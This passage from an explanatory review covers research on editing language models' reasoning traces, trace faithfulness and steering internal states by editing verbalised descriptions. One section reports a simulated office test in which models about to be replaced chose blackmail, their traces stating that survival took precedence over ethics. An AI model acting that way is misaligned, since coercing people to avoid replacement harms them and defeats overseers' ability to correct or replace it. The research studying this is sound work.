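On the easy science questions, the assistant hardly needed its trace, so editing the trace had little effect on its answers. On the logic questions, the trace influenced the answers without improving them. Larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the traces with rows of dots, which gave the assistant extra computation but no content, and accuracy did not improve. Rewording the traces made little difference. The assistant therefore seemed to use the meaning of the sentences, when it used them at all.

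### When reasoning models undo an edit

Newer models write much longer traces and often check their own work, which gives them more chances to reverse an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all of them could solve. They interrupted correct traces at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, although early edits lowered accuracy more than late ones.

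Expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", became more common right after most edits and seemed to help the models recover. Paraphrasing instead removed many of these expressions, and the models continued in the same confident style. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary traces and 7.6% after a paraphrase. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false statements. Lanham and colleagues may have found little effect from rewording because their four-sentence traces contained few expressions of doubt to remove.

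A model can also ignore an edit without visibly correcting it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of traces. In one case the mistake led the trace to conclude $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. Three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 did this on 55% to 78% of school maths problems, and openly corrected the mistake on fewer than 6%. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the original question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again.

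When a model's own mistakes led an unedited trace to a wrong conclusion on these problems, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model. A model can probably detect a planted mistake because it would not have made it, whereas its own mistakes tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge to avoid them. Tests with planted mistakes may therefore underestimate how much answers depend on the reasoning models normally write. These tests also replace right steps with wrong ones, which is the opposite of what a user does when correcting an explanation.

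### Which edits redirect the answer

The effect of an edit depends on which step is changed. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small share of the steps in a trace influence the final answer, and that these are mixed with steps that only look like reasoning. The evidence is mostly from mathematics.

One example in *Thought Branches* is set in a simulated office, where a model is about to be replaced and has found material it could use for blackmail. Traces that led to blackmail contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, even though they seem to state the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. They were also harder to remove, because the models tended to write the same idea again later, so a user who deletes a sentence may not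 get rid of its content.

The wording of an edit also affects how well it works. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote by hand had almost no effect on average. They then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences worked much better and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A correction typed by a user resembles the handwritten sentences, so an editing tool might work better if the model first rephrased the correction to fit its trace.

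In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models were only slightly able to detect changes to their traces and had trouble identifying what had changed. The weakness of handwritten edits therefore does not seem to come from models recognising them as tampering, though a model can still reject a sentence that doesn't fit, whoever wrote it.

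Small edits can be enough when they change what the model writes next. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), a model has to reason in Chinese and answer in English. An editor finds the first place where the reasoning breaks this rule and replaces a few tokens, extending the replacement until the model's next token differs from the original. The model then continues in Chinese by itself. It may also write its final answer in Chinese, which the editor then has to correct. The researchers train the model on these edits so that it learns to follow such instructions without help.

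### Correcting a faulty step and asking again

When a user corrects a mistake with a follow-up message, the faulty reasoning stays in the conversation and can continue to influence the model. An edit can overwrite the faulty step, which *Co-FactChecker* (2026) presents as the main advantage of editing. This advantage depends on how much a model keeps relying on its earlier steps after a user corrects them, which varies between models.

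Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea, which they describe in *Deep Interaction*. It works in five steps:

1. The user corrects the faulty step in the model's visible reasoning.
2. A program compares the two versions to find what changed.
3. It trims the reasoning before the correction, highlights the correction and removes most of what followed, which may rest on the original mistake.
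4. A language model condenses the result.
5. The original question and the condensed text go back to the model as a new prompt.

The model therefore starts again with a question and some guidance, rather than continuing its own edited trace as it did in Hippo. Zhou and colleagues chose this design partly because a model that receives nearly the same text again may repeat its original mistake.

They compared the method with ordinary follow-up messages on difficult science and maths problems.

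| Share of problems solved | At first | After one correction | Within four corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up messages | 54.2% | 65.2% | 80.4% |
| Edited reasoning | 54.2% | 74.9% | 86.7% |

One edit fixed 45% of the problems the model had first got wrong, compared with 24% for one message. Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of over 25% in correction success, with about 40% fewer tokens. The 25% is a relative increase averaged over several comparisons, and the increase varies by model. GPT-4o, for example, got the targeted step right after 78.9% of corrections, up from 67.4%, which is a relative increase of 17%. The increases for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 were similar. The token reduction is measured against a baseline that resent the full conversation each time, and covers only problems the model eventually solved.

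People wrote few of these corrections. The researchers first tested 400 problems by hand, then used a language model to compare each answer with a reference solution and write the feedback. On 200 hard problems, the model solved 172 within four rounds with feedback from students and 150 with feedback from the simulated user, so the simulated user was not unrealistically helpful. But it always had the reference solution, so the large-scale results show how well a model follows corrections from someone who knows the answer, which most people asking for help do not.

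Much of Deep Interaction's benefit may also come from giving the model a short, clean prompt rather than from the editing itself. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the editable response with three rounds of conversation history, the correction rate fell by 10.9%. It fell by 17.6% without the condensing step and by 23.3% without the trimming and highlighting. Another interactive method, tested over five rounds, reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for Deep Interaction.

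Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may also follow a wrong correction and invent reasons to support it. By contrast, models often recovered from the false steps that von Recum and colleagues planted. One likely reason is that Deep Interaction highlights the edit as guidance to follow, whereas a planted step looks like a tentative thought that the model can reconsider.

### Editing a reason written after the answer

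Suppose an assistant gives 7 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, then explains that 7 divides both numbers. A user could improve the explanation by adding that the quotients, 153 and 66, still share a factor of 3, but the answer above it would remain 7 because the model had finished its response before the edit.

If the user sends the edited explanation back, the model can use it to produce a new answer, probably 21. The edited text then works as an instruction or a hint, and the user could have typed the same correction into the chat instead. The original explanation still helped by giving the user something specific to correct.

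The same applies to reasoning summaries, which the reasoning model never reads. An app could let people edit a summary on screen, but the edit would have no effect unless the app sent it to the model with a request to answer again. An honest design would make this clear, for example with a button labelled "answer again using my changes".

A reasoning trace can behave like a post-hoc explanation even though it comes before the answer. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model writes it after its conclusion is already settled. On their easy science questions, the assistant would nearly always have given the same answer without the trace, so correcting a step in it would usually have had no more effect on the answer than correcting an explanation written afterwards.

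### Editing a description of an internal state

At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic turn this list into words and back. One model, the verbalizer, converts the numbers into a description. A second, the reconstructor, predicts the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

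This makes it possible to edit the words and convert the edit into numbers. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions to numbers and added the difference to Claude's state. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

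Those words were in the edited description, so the edit might only have made them more likely to appear. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector, although the edit did not tell it to choose an odd number.

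Vitenko (2026) applied the method to reasoning in *VERS*, using a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B. Reasoning models often stop to check work that is already correct, and the aim was to remove these checks. A single edit works as follows:

1. The verbalizer describes the model's state at a paragraph break. The last part of the description predicts what the model will write next.
2. Vitenko replaces that prediction with a fixed text. The "continue" edit predicts another step of the solution, and the "doubt" edit predicts a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that."
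3. The reconstructor converts the original description *e* and the edited description *e*′ into vectors, and subtracting them gives *δ* = *R*(*e*′) − *R*(*e*), where *R* is the reconstructor.
4. The program adds this difference to the model's state *h*, scaled to a quarter of the state's length: *h*′ = *h* + 0.25‖*h*‖ *δ*/‖*δ*‖.

Vitenko tested the edits at 200 ordinary paragraph breaks and at 200 breaks where the model had been about to write "Wait". The table shows how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt.

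| Change to the state | Break before "Wait" | Ordinary break |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector as long as the edits | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |

Each edit shifted how often the model expressed doubt in the intended direction, where that rate was not already near its limit. Compared with the random vector, the doubt edit raised the rate by 29 percentage points at ordinary breaks, and the continue edit lowered it by 20 points before "Wait". The random vector is an important control because any disturbance might change a model's behavior. The model still expressed doubt about three times in four after an edit meant to prevent it.

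To shorten whole solutions, Vitenko averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one trace into a single vector and added it at greater strength at paragraph breaks in other problems. On a standard set of school maths problems, the model used 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points, possibly because the vector removed useful checks along with useless ones. Asking the model to be concise reduced token use by 34.9% on the school problems with almost no loss of accuracy.

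A similar vector built from doubt edits did not make the model express more doubt over whole solutions. Five paraphrases of the continue text also produced noticeably different vectors, so a person using such a tool could make two edits that mean the same thing and get different results. The method also requires direct access to the model's internal state, which users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not have.

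### How faithfulness affects control

If a stated reason contributed to an answer, changing that reason should change the answer or at least make it less likely, but the change sometimes has to be made outside the explanation. Suppose an assistant answers 7, then accurately reports that it chose 7 because the question mentioned a professor who favours 7. Editing the report won't change the answer, but deleting the mention of the professor from the question may well. A faithful post-hoc explanation helps the user control the answer by identifying what to change.

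An unfaithful explanation can lead the user to edit the wrong part of the prompt. If the report had cited only the arithmetic, the user might have reworded the request for arithmetic several times without removing the mention of the professor from the question. The hint test results suggest that this will happen fairly often.

Changing a model's answer by editing its explanation does not prove that the original explanation was faithful. The answer may change because the model had relied on the original text, or because the edit gave it new information or an instruction. For example, adding "153 and 66 share a factor of 3" to a trace could lead the model to 21, even if it would otherwise have answered 7 only because of the professor.

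This possibility has not been ruled out for either of the two newest methods. Zhou and colleagues did not report testing the model in a new conversation with only the question and the user's correction. If that had worked equally well, the model's original reasoning would have been useful only for showing the user what to correct. Vitenko points out that the reconstructor might have produced an equally good vector from handwritten sentences about checking and continuing, without any description of the model's state. One description quoted a sentence that was not in the trace, and the descriptions captured the model's state much less well during mathematical reasoning than on ordinary text.

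Users can still base a good instruction on an unfaithful explanation if their correction contains everything the model needs, such as a missing fact, a rule or the right value for a step. Deleting a reason that had no influence, such as the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail scenario, works poorly because it gives the model no new information.

Such corrections also do not last. A user who supplies the missing factor of 3 gets 21 this time, but the assistant is just as likely to defer to a professor next time. To prevent that, the user has to know that deferring to the professor caused the error, and an explanation can reveal this only if it is faithful.
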